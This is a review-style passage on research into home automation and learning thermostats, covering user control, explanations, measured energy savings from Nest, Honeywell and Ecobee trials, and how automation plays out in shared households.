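Simulated faults don't show whether people who choose to automate their own homes have the same trouble. Anik and colleagues looked for such trouble on the forum where Home Assistant users help each other. Home Assistant had over 332,000 active installations in March 2024, and its developers estimated about a million users. People on the forum usually write their rules as text files in a format called YAML, so they are more technical than most smart-home owners.

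The researchers collected 438 discussions about automation from March to August 2022 and kept the 190 that included the user's file and an accepted answer with a concrete correction. In 129 of these, or 68%, the user had written a rule and needed help finding out why it did not work. Another 52 were about how to build something, and nine were about improving a rule that already worked.

Some of the common repairs only corrected formatting, such as quotation marks or indentation, and a better editor could prevent those mistakes. Others changed what the rule did, for example by replacing one type of trigger with another. When the team ran six publicly available file checkers on the 129 faulty files, none detected more than 14 of the problems, and none fixed any. These tools check whether a file follows the rules of the format, so they can miss a correctly formatted rule that turns on a light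 at the wrong time.

The forum posts can't show how often rules fail, because people rarely post about a rule that works. The selection also left out questions that nobody answered, so the hardest problems may be missing. But the posts do show that enthusiasts writing rules for their own homes get stuck when looking for faults, as the simulator participants did.

### Written rules and learned routines

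A written rule has one clear advantage over a learned schedule, since manual adjustments don't change it. A rule that set the temperature at 6 p.m. would have overridden the Californian's family every evening of his daughter's visit, but unlike the Nest's schedule, it would have been right again when she left. A rule is also easier to remove for good, because the system won't relearn it from next week's adjustments.

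The disadvantage of a rule is that it stays the same when circumstances change. The light in Zhang and colleagues' study came on at 6:20 p.m., which was fine for part of the year but too late in winter. The Home Assistant rule for the office avoids this problem because it depends on the height of the sun. The user wanted the light on when it was dark, and wrote the rule to respond to darkness instead of a fixed time. This works when a sensor or a calculation can detect the relevant condition. Neither could have detected the nanny's new hours for a heating rule in the PreHeat trial, but PreHeat's predictions adjusted to them.

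Trace2TAP, a research system for offices, combines learning from behavior with user-approved rules. It records sensor readings and what people do by hand, works out trigger-action rules that fit the record, and lets people choose which to use. If they later reverse an automatic action, it proposes a modified rule. Users can therefore inspect an inferred habit, written as a rule, before the system acts on it.

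The developers tested Trace2TAP in seven offices. Participants often picked the rules it ranked highly, but sometimes chose ones that scored worse on the usual measures of accuracy, precision and recall. Precision is the share of a rule's actions that match what people did, and recall is the share of people's actions that the rule would have performed. A person might prefer a rule that misses some occasions to one that sometimes turns off the lights while they are still working. Records of their past behavior don't show which error would bother them more, so the software could not have made that choice for them.

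## Thermostats that suggest, ask or explain before acting

From about 2014, researchers built heating and cooling systems that, like Trace2TAP, left more of the decisions to the user. They hoped to keep the benefits of prediction without the loss of control that Nest owners had complained about. These designs are called mixed initiative because either the user or the system can suggest or start an action. They fall between a manual thermostat, which changes nothing until somebody touches it, and a fully automatic one, which acts first and can only be overridden afterward. A mixed-initiative thermostat might propose a schedule and wait for an answer, or act at once but within limits the user has set.

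### Three thermostats and a changing price

Alan, Shann and colleagues (2016) studied thermostats that acted within limits in *It is too Hot*. For four weeks in February and March 2015, 30 British households heated their homes at a price that changed every half hour, between 5p and 35p. Nobody could approve a response to each of the 48 price changes a day, so the thermostat had to act by itself. To make the prices matter, the researchers gave each household a £100 budget, deducted the cost of running its boiler, and paid out the rest.

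Ten households got a manual design. They moved four sliders to say how warm they wanted the house at different prices, and the thermostat followed those settings. The other twenty got one of two learning designs, which estimated the same relationship from the temperatures people asked for:

setpoint = temperature wanted if energy were free − price sensitivity × current price

Both learning designs used Bayesian inference, treating each request as imperfect evidence and combining it with earlier requests. The following example uses settings from *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (McAreavey, Liu and colleagues, 2024) for a later system that used the same method. The system initially sets the temperature to 22°C minus 0.245 times the price in pence, which gives 17.1°C at 20p. If somebody then asks for 20°C at that price, the formula becomes roughly 22.2 minus 0.173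 times the price. The setpoint at 20p rises to 18.7°C, which is still lower than the person asked for. The setpoint at 35p also rises, from 13.4°C to 16.1°C, although the person has expressed no view about that price.

When someone changed the temperature, the "direct learning" thermostat went straight to a newly calculated temperature, so people sometimes had to press the button several times to move it half a degree. The "indirect learning" thermostat held the requested temperature for an hour, showing a countdown, and then returned to the calculated one.

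Both also had a "boost" button that turned the heating on for an hour without affecting the learning. This was a working version of the exception flag that Yang and Newman had proposed. Households with direct learning pressed it about 7 times on average during the month, and those with indirect learning about 14 times. Pressing it warmed the house, so people had an immediate reason to use it and didn't need to think about what the thermostat was learning. But boost could only add heat, and only for an hour, so it would not have helped the Californian whose pregnant daughter wanted the house cooler for the length of her stay.

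Most people who had an idea of how the thermostat learned said, correctly, that it matched temperatures to prices. Some thought it repeated their settings at the same time of day, though none of them had heard of the Nest. That mistake was more common with indirect learning. Two doctoral students in computer science made it, while an antiques dealer with the direct design described the learning accurately. Indirect learning applied people's request for an hour, which made it less obvious that the request had also changed a formula.

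Alan and colleagues found that people in all three groups mostly felt in control, and everyone they interviewed was happy for the thermostat to respond to prices. One man said he would let it take over as long as it was "very straightforward for me to override", and a woman said she simply gave the system orders. Both had the manual design, so their comments are weak evidence about learning. The only two complaints about automatically chosen temperatures came from people with direct learning. One came home to a house that was far too hot, and the other wanted the thermostat to let her decide more.

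The logs showed no significant differences in use between the designs, which is unsurprising with ten homes in each group. However, there is some evidence against direct learning. Its users moved the sliders, which erased everything the thermostat had learned, about once for every two ordinary adjustments, compared with about once for every seven with indirect learning. McAreavey and colleagues, drawing on this study and a later analysis of it, describe indirect learning as the design users preferred. That conclusion is somewhat uncertain because each household tried only one design.

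The thermostats may also have been trying to learn a preference that many households did not have. Alan said in a University of Southampton summary that most people lowered the temperature when prices were high. But McAreavey and colleagues report that in the later analysis, price had a statistically significant effect on the chosen temperature for only 20% of users. People also cared about the weather, who was home, and whether they were cooking or about to shower, none of which the formula included.

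### Schedules by email

ThermoCoach, developed at the universities of Virginia and Michigan, never changed a thermostat without permission. For six weeks, motion and Bluetooth sensors recorded when people were home. The software estimated how likely the house was to be occupied at each time of day, then drafted schedules that kept the household's usual temperatures but added setbacks for the hours when the house tended to be empty. It emailed the household its current schedule alongside three alternatives, which people could activate or edit by clicking a button.

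| Option | Estimated energy saving | Predicted effect on comfort |
|---|---|---|
| High Comfort | 5% | Barely any change |
| Energy Saver | 7% | Possibly a slight decrease |
| Super Energy Saver | 10% | A decrease |

The researchers tested ThermoCoach for 12 weeks in the summer of 2014 around Charlottesville, Virginia. Every home received a Nest. One group programmed it by hand, another used Auto-Schedule and Auto-Away, and a third programmed it by hand and received a single ThermoCoach email in August. Accounts of the trial differ on whether there were 39 or 40 homes. Of these households, 36 completed the interviews, including 13 in the ThermoCoach group.

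Homes with ThermoCoach saved 4.7% more energy than those with manual programming and 12.4% more than those with automation, according to Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues, in *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?* The second figure overstates the benefit of suggestions because the automated homes did worse than the manual ones. In *ThermoCoach*, Pisharoty (2014) reported that, compared with manual programming, energy cost was 5% lower with ThermoCoach and 7% higher with the Nest's schedules, so more than half of the gap between suggestion and automation came from the automation performing badly. The Nests were also running software that preceded the November 2014 redesign.

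Yang and colleagues give no confidence interval for either saving. With 13 homes in the group, a few households that went on vacation or liked a cool bedroom could have shifted the result by several percentage points. Pisharoty called the trial a pilot, and the 4.7% is a promising estimate that could be far from the true saving.

The evidence that the email changed people's schedules is much stronger. Before it went out, 15 of the 36 homes kept one temperature all day. All six of those in the ThermoCoach group added a setback, and none of the other nine did. If the email had made no difference and six of the 15 would have added a setback anyway, the chance that those six were exactly the ones that received it would be 1 in 5,005. The researchers noticed this pattern after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than if they had predicted it, but it is still hard to dismiss.

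In the interviews, people said that having several options made them feel the decision was theirs. One woman chose High Comfort because her injured husband would be home all summer, which no one could have predicted from earlier occupancy records. A man who had grown up believing that a constant temperature was most efficient tried a setback because the mildest option seemed safe. Another man accepted the Super Energy Saver schedule but capped the temperature at 78°F because he still doubted that larger setbacks saved energy. Eight of the 13 homes adopted a schedule based on the suggestions, several after changing it.

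The five that declined mostly had good reasons. Some already kept the house at 80°F and found a suggested 88°F absurd. One woman rejected a warmer bedroom because she was having hot flashes. Seventy percent of the homes in the trial had pets, but ThermoCoach did not account for them and proposed 87°F for a house with rabbits. An automatic system with the same information would have made the same mistake and left the rabbits hot until somebody came home. But asking did not catch every error. One family accepted a schedule and only later saw that it was too warm for their fish.

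Agreeing to a schedule did not mean that people knew what was in it. Liz, a participant in the ThermoCoach study, accepted one and thought it worked well. She sometimes found the thermostat set to 83°F and turned it down, but it never occurred to her to check the schedule. At the final interview she learned that the 83°F setback was part of the schedule she had approved. She suggested that ThermoCoach should send another message when someone keeps overriding its recommendation. In another home, the chosen schedule never took effect because of a technical error, and nobody noticed until the final interview.

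In *Reef* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2017), the Michigan team later proposed recommending both temperatures and schedules. People would have more to judge, because a suggested temperature depends on their comfort as well as on when they are out.

### When people want an explanation

ThermoCoach asked before it acted, but a heating system that has to respond within minutes can't always do that, so Skrebe and Stumpf (2017) at City, University of London studied explanations instead. In *An exploratory study to design constrained engagement in smart heating systems*, they took 14 people through five imagined situations with a heat pump that sometimes warmed the house early or delayed heating when demand on the energy network was high. The participants said what they would do and helped sketch the screen they would want to see.

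Participants wanted to step in when the system did something unexpected or threatened their comfort, but small temperature differences didn't bother them much. When they imagined waking at 5 a.m. in a warm room because the system was preheating for the morning, nine said they would lower the target temperature to stop it. A few would have changed the schedule, and one complained about having to enter 8 a.m. instead of 7 to make the heating start later. A system learning from that entry would have recorded the wrong waking time. In another scenario, however, the researchers explained that preheating avoided a period of high demand, and everyone accepted it.

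Several participants objected to not being told when the system delayed their heating, and some wanted a way to opt out. One was annoyed that it had taken control away and then offered £5. Participants asked how long the delay would last, why it was happening and what they would gain. People are more patient with a hypothetical cold house than a real one, so these answers are better evidence of what people want to know than of how much disruption they would accept.

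Stumpf, Skrebe and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining smart heating systems to discourage fiddling with optimized behavior*, tested explanations on 60 people. Groups of 15 saw simulated heating decisions with a written explanation, a graph, both or neither. Explanations, especially written ones, helped people describe what the system was doing more accurately, but didn't increase their trust in it or their sense of understanding it. People who thought they understood the system better trusted it more, whether or not they had seen an explanation.

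This complicates the hope that explanations will lead people to trust a system exactly as much as it deserves. The purpose of the explanation also matters. As the title indicates, Stumpf and colleagues wanted to discourage people from interfering with settings that the software had already optimized. That makes sense when the software is right and the user has misunderstood how a heat pump works. But if the software has mistaken a visitor's preference for the household's, a persuasive explanation would discourage people from correcting it.

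### What explanations helped people notice

McAreavey and colleagues tested explanations in real homes for longer. For seven weeks in early 2023, 18 people in ten English households used a smart valve on one radiator per home, controlled by a web application called Squid. Squid used the indirect learning method from the 2015 study, with separate formulas for nights, mornings, weekdays, evenings and weekends. It showed people what it had learned in a log of every change, a chart of temperature against price, and a gauge of their price sensitivity. Four detailed charts on another page showed how each adjustment had altered the formula.

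No participant seemed to believe that Squid learned from the time of day alone, as some people had mistakenly believed in 2015. Participants could describe the inputs and outputs of the learning, but still couldn't say how one adjustment changed the result. One woman knew that Squid learned from her adjustments but said she hadn't really considered that while making them.

After three weeks, participants ranked six parts of the application by how much they used them. Everybody put the main controls first, while the log came second to last and the page with the detailed charts came last. "I don't need the graphs," one man said, comparing Squid to a robot vacuum cleaner that he judged by how full its bin was. Many people misread the gauge, and the shaded areas that represented uncertainty confused most of them. One man correctly took "preferred temperature if energy were free" as a claim about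 something he had never done.

In the second part of the study, the researchers secretly interfered with the learning. They told participants to watch for attacks and offered £10 for each one correctly diagnosed. The software could not distinguish an attacker's adjustments from a resident's, so this also tested whether people can spot a preference that the system has learned wrongly.

| Interference | Where the evidence was | How participants fared |
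|---|---|---|
| 40 false requests for 7.5°C or 10°C in 20 minutes | In the log, the chart and the gauge | Easiest to detect |
| The same requests over an hour, with no log entries for the requests themselves | In the chart, the gauge and the log's record of changes to the formula | Harder |
| Energy prices tripled for five hours | In the displayed prices and the log | Much the hardest |

The log worked well when it contained a request that nobody in the house had made. One man looked only for such entries, so he would have missed the hidden requests, even though the log still showed how they had changed the formula. Others found the hidden requests because the gauge or the chart looked wrong. When the researchers tripled the price, the chart looked normal because the formula had not changed and was responding correctly to a false price. Two women realized the price was false because they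 understood how temperature should depend on it.

The same knowledge prevented a false alarm when one of those women found the setpoint at 15°C and suspected an attack. She then saw from the chart that the formula prescribed this setting at about 30p. But other participants treated any reading in the red part of the gauge as proof of interference, even though their own adjustments could have put it there.

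These people had received training and a warning, knew what to look for, and could earn money by finding it. Someone whose thermostat slowly learns a guest's habits has none of those advantages, so the study shows roughly the best that such explanations could do. When people did detect an attack, the main remedy was to reset the learning, and one man gave up on teaching Squid because he expected to have to start again after the next attack.

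### Whether people would keep answering

These studies partly support the objection that people will stop answering a thermostat's questions, as Nest owners stopped looking at their schedules. Two of the ThermoCoach households that did not adopt or edit a schedule said they were too busy, and one of the two did not remember the email. Squid's users ignored most of its explanations within three weeks, even though the researchers called them weekly to keep them involved.

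A household that never opened ThermoCoach's email kept its existing schedule and at worst went on wasting energy, whereas one that doesn't notice an automatic change gets a schedule nobody chose. Inattention therefore makes suggestions less useful without causing new errors, at least until someone accepts one and, like Liz, forgets what it contained.

How a system asks also seems to matter. Alan and colleagues cite an eight-month study of 18 households in which text messages suggesting when to do the laundry worked better than emails. Kruusimagi, Sharples and Robinson (2017), in *Living with an autonomous spatiotemporal home heating system*, followed three homes with self-learning heating for five to six months. The app asked for feedback when it detected someone in a room it had predicted would be empty. They concluded that it was best to ask rarely, with a clear reason, when the system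 could not infer the answer. They also found that how closely people watched the temperature predicted overrides better than their discomfort did. Waiting for people to object would therefore have missed those who were uncomfortable but not paying attention.

Another way to save attention is to ask once about a whole series of changes. The Behavioural Insights Team (2017), a British research organization, evaluated a version of Nest's Seasonal Savings that about 10,000 homes could choose to join. The customer answered one question, and the thermostat then made small adjustments over several weeks. With the sliders in the 2015 study, people likewise decided once how much warmth to give up at each price and left the half-hourly decisions to the software.

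None of the trials lasted long enough to settle the objection. ThermoCoach sent one suggestion in one summer to well-educated people who mostly wanted to save energy, and the researchers interviewed them about two months later. Whitehouse's team planned a longer study covering several seasons (Mather, 2015, *Researchers aim for smarter people, not smarter thermostats*). A single email can't show whether people would read the tenth, or whether they would start clicking "activate" without looking. It also came from the only system in the house that was sending suggestions. If thirty devices each sent one a month, the household would have about one decision a day to make.

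## Whether smart thermostats saved energy

Manufacturers promised that learning thermostats would lower energy bills, and researchers can check this with meter readings even when owners have stopped paying attention. A thermostat that correctly predicts when people are out or asleep can heat and cool the house less without making them uncomfortable, while one that predicts badly will heat empty rooms or annoy people until they override it. But energy use is only a rough test of prediction, because a thermostat can also save energy in other ways, such as by running a heat pump more efficiently.

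### Compared with what?

In 2014, Nest Labs estimated that its redesigned Auto-Schedule saved 23.1% for cooling and 19.5% for heating. It simulated these savings using customers' temperature settings from their first four weeks with the thermostat, and compared the learned schedule with a home kept constantly at the customer's 90th-percentile temperature. For heating, the household's setting was at or below that temperature 90% of the time, so the simulated home was always about as warm as the real one ever got.

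A hypothetical household shows how much this comparison matters. Suppose it is 40°F outside and heating energy is proportional to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. With a new thermostat, the house spends twelve hours a day at 70°F and twelve at 62°F, so it averages 66°F, or 26 degrees warmer than outside.

| What the household is assumed to have done before | Average gap | Apparent saving |
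|---|---|---|
| Constant 72°F | 32 degrees | 19% |
| Constant 70°F (its own 90th percentile) | 30 degrees | 13% |
| 70°F for twelve hours and 66°F for twelve, set by hand | 28 degrees | 7% |
| 70°F for twelve hours and 62°F for twelve, set by hand | 26 degrees | None |

The household uses its new thermostat the same way in every row, and only its assumed past differs.

A baseline taken from people's own settings can even make waste look like a saving. If the same household starts turning the heat up to 74°F for three of its twelve warm hours, it uses more energy, because the average gap grows to 26.5 degrees. But its 90th-percentile temperature is now 74°F, so the baseline gap rises to 34 degrees and the apparent saving from 13% to 22%.

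A constant temperature is a fair baseline for people who keep one. *Energy Savings from Google Nest Thermostats* (Google Nest, 2024) cites federal survey figures showing that about half of American households without a smart thermostat mostly left their heating at one temperature in 2020. But when the company surveyed its customers, 65% of ordinary Nest owners said they had previously had a programmable thermostat, and 71% of those said it had been running a program.

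### What the bills showed

With utility bills, researchers can measure savings without assuming how people set their old thermostats. Nest Labs' *Energy Savings from the Nest Learning Thermostat* (2015) compared customers' bills from before and after installation, using other households as a comparison group. In 735 homes, gas use fell by the equivalent of 9.6% of the gas used for heating. In 624 homes with air conditioning, electricity use fell by the equivalent of 17.5% of the electricity used for heating and cooling.

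Heating savings were about half of the 20% that Nest had projected from its models. Nest attributed the gap to its customers' old settings. Judging by the survey, these were already 8% to 10% more efficient than a constant temperature, and customers who already turned the heat down at night couldn't save that energy again.

Bills also change for reasons unrelated to the thermostat. In 34% of the comparison homes, which had not installed a Nest, gas use rose or fell by more than 10% from one year to the next, even after Nest adjusted for the weather. Averaging over hundreds of homes evens out these changes, but only if gas use in the two groups would have changed in the same way without the thermostat.

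A fair comparison is hard to arrange when people choose whether to buy the device. Buyers may care more about saving energy than other people do, which would exaggerate the benefit. Google Nest notes that buyers are also more likely to have a baby, build an addition or get an electric car, which would hide some of the savings by raising energy use. Pecan Street (2023), a research organization, estimated that homes with self-adjusting thermostats used 24.5% less energy from June to September than homes without them. The thermostats were not randomly assigned, so some of that difference may come from the kind of household that owns one.

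Google Nest's review covers eight independent American studies, in which the thermostat saved an average of 10% on heating and 13% on cooling. The results ranged from 5% to 16%. All eight studies date from 2014 to 2016, and the company found no later ones that met its criteria. It excluded utilities' evaluations of their rebate programs, some of which had found low or negative savings, because household changes such as a new baby or an electric car can bias the results. That reason is sensible, but the exclusion also removes many of the least favorable results.

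One of the eight was the Bonneville Power Administration's pilot in Washington State, which ran from 2013 to 2015 in 176 homes with heat pumps. *Nest Learning Thermostat Pilot Program Savings Assessment* (Kelsven, Weber and Urbatsch, 2016) estimated an average saving of 841 kilowatt-hours a year, which was 4% of a home's electricity use, or 12% of its use for heating and cooling. Individual homes ranged from one that used 5,682 kilowatt-hours more than before to one that used 9,506 less.

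The pilot's average saving of 841 kilowatt-hours is less certain than it looks. Kelsven and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 337 to 1,345 kilowatt-hours, but this reflects only the variation among homes that got a Nest. They calculated the saving by subtracting the average drop in a comparison group of just 40 homes. That drop was measured at 262 kilowatt-hours, but the true change could plausibly have been anything from a rise of 710 to a drop of 1,234. Combining both sources of uncertainty gives an interval from about 250 kilowatt-hours of extra use to about 1,900 of savings. The pilot alone is therefore compatible with no saving, though it agrees with the other studies.

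### The California experiments

Brandon and colleagues dealt with self-selection by assigning thermostats at random. They analyzed two experiments with customers of Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, and published the latest version of their results in November 2024. Recruiters signed up 1,385 households at malls, markets and festivals in 2012 and early 2013. Half were offered a free smart thermostat with professional installation, and the rest kept their existing thermostats.

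The thermostat was a Honeywell, not a Nest. Users set a schedule for each day of the week and could change the temperature from a phone or computer. The device did not learn a schedule from their adjustments, but it did learn how fast the house warmed and cooled so that it could reach each setpoint on time. It also showed users how their settings compared with those of similar households. When users made a temporary change that saved energy, it gave them the option of making the change permanent.

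About 73% of the households that received the offer ended up with the thermostat. Brandon and colleagues compared all the households randomly chosen to receive the offer with all those that weren't, then scaled up the difference to allow for the homes where nobody installed the device. Comparing only the homes that installed it with the control group would have brought back self-selection, because the people who went through with the installation might have been unusual.

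| | Electricity | Natural gas |
|---|---|---|
| Average use in the control group | 1.140 kWh an hour | 1.298 therms a day |
| Estimated effect of the thermostat | 0.1% less | 1.7% more |
| Approximate 95% confidence interval | 3.9% less to 3.7% more | 2.2% less to 5.6% more |
| Saving that engineers had predicted | 1.3% | 4.0% |

The gas result rules out the engineers' prediction. The electricity result is less decisive because a 1.3% saving is well within the interval, although Brandon and colleagues say their most detailed model rejects that figure.

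These are percentages of all the energy a home uses, so they look smaller than Nest's, which are percentages of heating or cooling alone. As a share of all the gas a home used, the saving in Nest's study of bills was about 7% (56 therms out of 774). The California experiments clearly rule out a gas saving that large for the Honeywell, but not for the Nest, which had features the Honeywell lacked.

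Brandon and colleagues looked for an explanation in logs from 372 of the thermostats. People used the schedule, unlike many owners of older programmable thermostats. At least half entered a setpoint on the day of installation, and the average scheduled temperatures were in line with government advice on saving energy. But users overrode their schedules about 1.7 times a day, usually with a warmer setting in winter or a cooler one in summer.

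Households that scheduled more setpoints than the median used about 8% less gas than the control group, and the top tenth used about 19% less. Brandon and colleagues caution that these differences are not causal, since people who make detailed schedules may be thriftier anyway. Scheduling was not linked to lower electricity use, and households that made few overrides did not save a statistically significant amount of gas.

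Overrides probably explain part of the missing savings, but the evidence is indirect because the team could not see the temperatures in the control homes, where people were presumably adjusting their old thermostats too. For overrides to explain the result, the new thermostat must have led people to make more of them, or it must have saved less between overrides than engineers assumed. Clapp, one of the researchers, favors the first explanation. He told the journalist Sofia Quaglia that easy control might encourage people to meddle with the temperature.

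### When the price changes through the day

Most of the California households paid the same price for electricity at all hours, so they saved no money by shifting their cooling to another time. On 18 days when the utility asked customers to use less, homes with the new thermostat used 4.0% less electricity. This is weak evidence, because Brandon and colleagues tested many subgroups and found no such effect when the alerts came from the state's grid operator.

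Automation has done better where prices vary. In *Empowering Consumers Through Data and Smart Technology*, Harding and Lamarche report a large randomized trial in which households with smart thermostats cut their energy use by up to 48% in the most expensive hours. The households shifted much of that use to cheaper hours, so their total saving was much smaller.

Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, studied people in Ontario who had owned an Ecobee thermostat for at least a year. In August 2019, Ecobee invited a random 1,319 of 2,133 households to turn on a feature that cools the house in advance when electricity is cheap and lets it get warmer when electricity is expensive. Owners chose how far the feature could go on a scale from 1 to 5.

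Between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m., the feature cut the air conditioner's compressor run time by about 44 minutes, or 88%. The compressor would otherwise have run for only about 50 minutes in those six hours, so the feature saved only 22 to 29 Canadian cents a day. On average, homes were only about a quarter of a degree further from the temperature people preferred. The extra discomfort fell mainly on the third of households where somebody was usually home during the day.

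Owners rarely overrode the feature, and Blonz and colleagues found little sign that they turned it off later. These results contrast sharply with California's, but the trials differed in more than the price of electricity. The Ontario households already knew their thermostats, had agreed to a particular kind of change, and could limit it in advance. The feature also didn't need to infer a habit, because it started from a schedule the owner had set and prices the utility had published.

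*The Impact of Climate Change* compared thermostat users within the same city and found that those who let the device choose between heating and cooling reacted less to changes in the outdoor temperature. Their heating use stayed high. These households had chosen to automate, so they may have differed from the other users in other ways.

### How much of the saving came from learning

The studies of energy bills measure the combined effect of a Nest's learned schedule, occupancy sensing, phone controls and energy displays, so the learning may account for only part of a 10% saving.

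The California experiments suggest that a phone app and a good scheduling screen do not save much by themselves. A pilot in Indiana, which Nest Labs also describes, supports this. A utility had contractors install Nests in 300 homes and ordinary programmable thermostats in another 300. Homes with a Nest saved 12.5% on heating, compared with 5.0% for the others. The Nest households in the pilot used the phone app much less than typical Nest owners did, so remote control probably does not explain most of the difference.

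The learned schedule may explain some of the difference. Contractors had set up the ordinary thermostats, but by the end of the pilot only 37% of participants seemed to rely on their program. A thermostat that maintains a setback without effort from the owner has an advantage over one that people put on hold. However, the two kinds of thermostat saved nearly the same amount on cooling, 13.9% and 13.1%, though those estimates are less precise.

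Occupancy sensing is another possible explanation. *Thriller in Asilomar* (Lieb, Dimetrosky and Rubado, 2016) describes an Oregon pilot in which staff randomly assigned applicants to buy either a Nest or a Honeywell Lyric at a steep discount. Homes that installed a Nest used about 6% less gas for heating, while those that installed a Lyric used about 5% more. The Nest's occupancy-sensing feature, Auto-Away, came switched on, and 88% of users left it on. Lyric users had to set up a feature that tracked their phones, and only half were using it by the second survey.

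Those figures cover only the minority who installed their thermostats. When Lieb and colleagues included everyone assigned a thermostat, neither result was statistically significant. Lyric owners also had far more trouble with installation, so those who completed it may not have been comparable with the Nest group.

Some of the savings did not depend on anyone's habits. An earlier Oregon pilot found a 12% saving in homes with heat pumps, and its evaluators attributed much of it to a feature that limits backup electric heating. In the Bonneville pilot, researchers metered the heat pumps in a few homes, and *A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall* reports usable data from eight. The average heating cycle lengthened from 13.6 to 29.8 minutes after the Nest was installed. Heat pumps use a lot of energy starting up, so fewer, longer cycles can save some. One household kept its home slightly warmer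 than before, yet its compressor ran much less. The researchers had only a few weeks of data from before the installation, so they could not estimate savings from these measurements.

The best evidence that automatic schedule changes can save energy comes from Seasonal Savings, a Nest feature that gradually shifts a customer's temperatures. Nest Labs claimed in 2013 that it would cut heating and cooling by 5% to 10%. Google later tested it in dozens of randomized trials covering 1.9 million thermostats between 2017 and 2020, and found average savings of 4.1% for heating and 3.3% for cooling. Both groups in each trial already had a Nest, so the display and the app can't explain these savings.

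But Seasonal Savings saves energy by making small changes people did not ask for, rather than by predicting what they want. It backs off if they turn the dial, much as Mozer's house tried dimmer lights. Its success shows that many people will accept slightly less heating or cooling than they chose, at least when they have agreed to the experiment.

The ThermoCoach trial came closest to isolating the effect of the learned schedule, and its automated homes used more energy than homes where people programmed the thermostat by hand. A larger trial could switch Auto-Schedule on at random in otherwise identical thermostats and measure energy use. Nest's 2014 placebo trial had a similar design, but the company published how often people turned the dial, not how much energy they used.

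## When the person affected did not set up the system

Studies of energy bills usually count a household as one user, and so does a thermostat with a single dial. The original Nest did not distinguish between residents when someone changed the temperature. In a shared home, "the user's habit" can therefore be a mix of several people's habits.

Suppose one partner likes 68°F and the other 74°F. Every evening the first turns the heat down at six and the second turns it up at seven. A thermostat that averaged their settings would hold 71°F, which neither of them asked for. The average would also favor whoever adjusted the dial more often. If the second partner made four adjustments for every one by the first, it would be 72.8°F. A thermostat that predicted every adjustment perfectly would not resolve the disagreement either. It would drop to 68°F at six and rise to 74°F at seven every night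 on its own.

In *From Today's Augmented Houses to Tomorrow's Smart Homes*, Mennicken, Vermeulen and Huang call this a "mixed message" and argue that it will probably produce a home that suits nobody. They think automatic control could already work fairly well for someone who lives alone and keeps regular hours, and give Mozer's house as an example.

The Colorado professor who entered his Nest schedule by hand was trying to keep his family's adjustments from shaping it. He lived with another adult and two children, who in his view set the temperature unnecessarily high or low and often forgot to change it before going out. He would have considered a learned schedule wrong even if it had matched their habits exactly. Yang and Newman interviewed only him in that household, so his family's opinion of the schedule is unknown. In other homes, they noticed that people who had not chosen the Nest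 often used it like their old thermostat. Those people may not have realized that their adjustments were also training it.

### One person usually sets up the home

In a 2012 study, Mennicken and Huang distinguished between "drivers", who bring technology into a home, "responsibles", who look after it, and passive users, who live with the result. They studied 22 people, of whom ten lived in seven smart homes, five were planning or building one, and seven sold or installed the technology. In *We Just Use What They Give Us*, Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021) called the people who add new functions "pilots" and everyone else "passengers". They concluded from a survey and interviews that such pairings are common in shared homes. The homes reflected the pilots' values, and passengers found it harder to fit the devices into their daily lives.

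The person who sets up a smart home is often a man. *Protection, Productivity and Pleasure in the Smart Home* (Strengers, Kennedy and colleagues, 2019) is based on visits to 31 Australian households that had adopted the technology early, and interviews with 42 people. Most of the households included somebody, usually a man, who worked in a technical field and was enthusiastic about the devices. One man spent up to 12 hours a week on his system. Men also did most of the automation meant to save energy, though other people's everyday routines often undermined their efforts. If a wife opens a window for fresh air, for example, a husband who has programmed the heating may see her as spoiling his plan.

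Smart-home technology can also benefit people who usually have less control, as it did for two women in the Australian study who had chosen it for their own purposes. One, a single mother who ran a company, used a voice assistant to keep track of her work and her children. The other, who had a severe disability, could use her phone to see who was at her front door and let them in, which made her more secure and spared her some exhaustion. She hoped that more such technology would make her less dependent on carers.

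The same features can be used on people who did not choose them. One father in the study watched his children on camera without their knowledge while he and his wife were out, to check whether they were doing their homework. Other participants worried that somebody could use a smart lock to lock a partner out. Strengers and colleagues warn about domestic abuse based on other research and on how much control one resident had over the others, though they did not find abuse in these homes.

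Geeng and Roesner's study of 18 people, summarized in *A Survey of User Perspectives on Security and Privacy* (2022), found that smart homes tended to reproduce the existing balance of power. Parents already had authority over their children before they had cameras, but a child can more easily notice a parent standing in the doorway than one watching on a phone.

### What the other residents see

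Interviewers often hear only from the enthusiast who set up the system. For *User Perceptions and Experiences with Smart Homes*, Schulz, Youssef and colleagues (2024) recruited at least two people from each of 16 shared homes, 35 in all. Participants completed tasks in a notebook over about two weeks, and 14 of them gave interviews. Toward the end of each joint interview, the researchers asked the person who ran the system to leave so that they could talk to the others alone.

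In one task, participants marked the home's devices on a floor plan. Those who ran the system mostly also drew the connections between devices, while the others tended to draw the devices without connections. This difference matters when something goes wrong. If opening a window turns off the heating, a resident who does not know the two are connected will look for the fault in the radiator.

One woman laughed when asked what the smart home was for her and said, "My husband's hobby?" Another felt a camera was following her when she went to the kitchen at night. But several people who had doubted they needed the technology came to like it. All the participants had lived in a smart home for at least a year and agreed to discuss it with someone they lived with, so the study probably missed couples who had fallen out over the devices or removed them.

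Apthorpe, Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2020), in *You, Me, and IoT*, conducted 13 interviews and surveyed 508 people in shared American homes. They found that the devices gave some people more independence and more free time together, but also caused arguments about monitoring, sharing and technical faults. Apthorpe and colleagues blamed part of the conflict on unclear documentation, which left people in the same house with contradictory ideas of how a device worked.

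### Schedules for other people's bedrooms

The most detailed evidence about families comes from Taiwan. For *You Can't Just Automate It*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) visited 21 families and spoke to 23 parents and 23 children aged 7 to 12. Ten fathers had automated the air conditioning in their children's bedrooms, but mothers more often dealt with the nights when the schedule did not fit.

In one family, an engineer set a schedule for his daughter's air conditioner, but she did not fall asleep at the same time every night, so his wife had to wait until the girl was asleep and then switch on the automatic shutoff herself. She often forgot, and in the morning her husband would find the air conditioner running and message her about it. The automation had created a new task for her and let him notice when she missed it. In another family, a girl woke and cried within five minutes of the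 air conditioning going off, so her mother adjusted it according to how the girl slept.

Visitors disrupted the schedules too. One grandmother, who preferred ordinary switches, turned the air conditioner off by hand when she came to stay. Sometimes the family found out only when the unit did not come on as scheduled and the room got hot.

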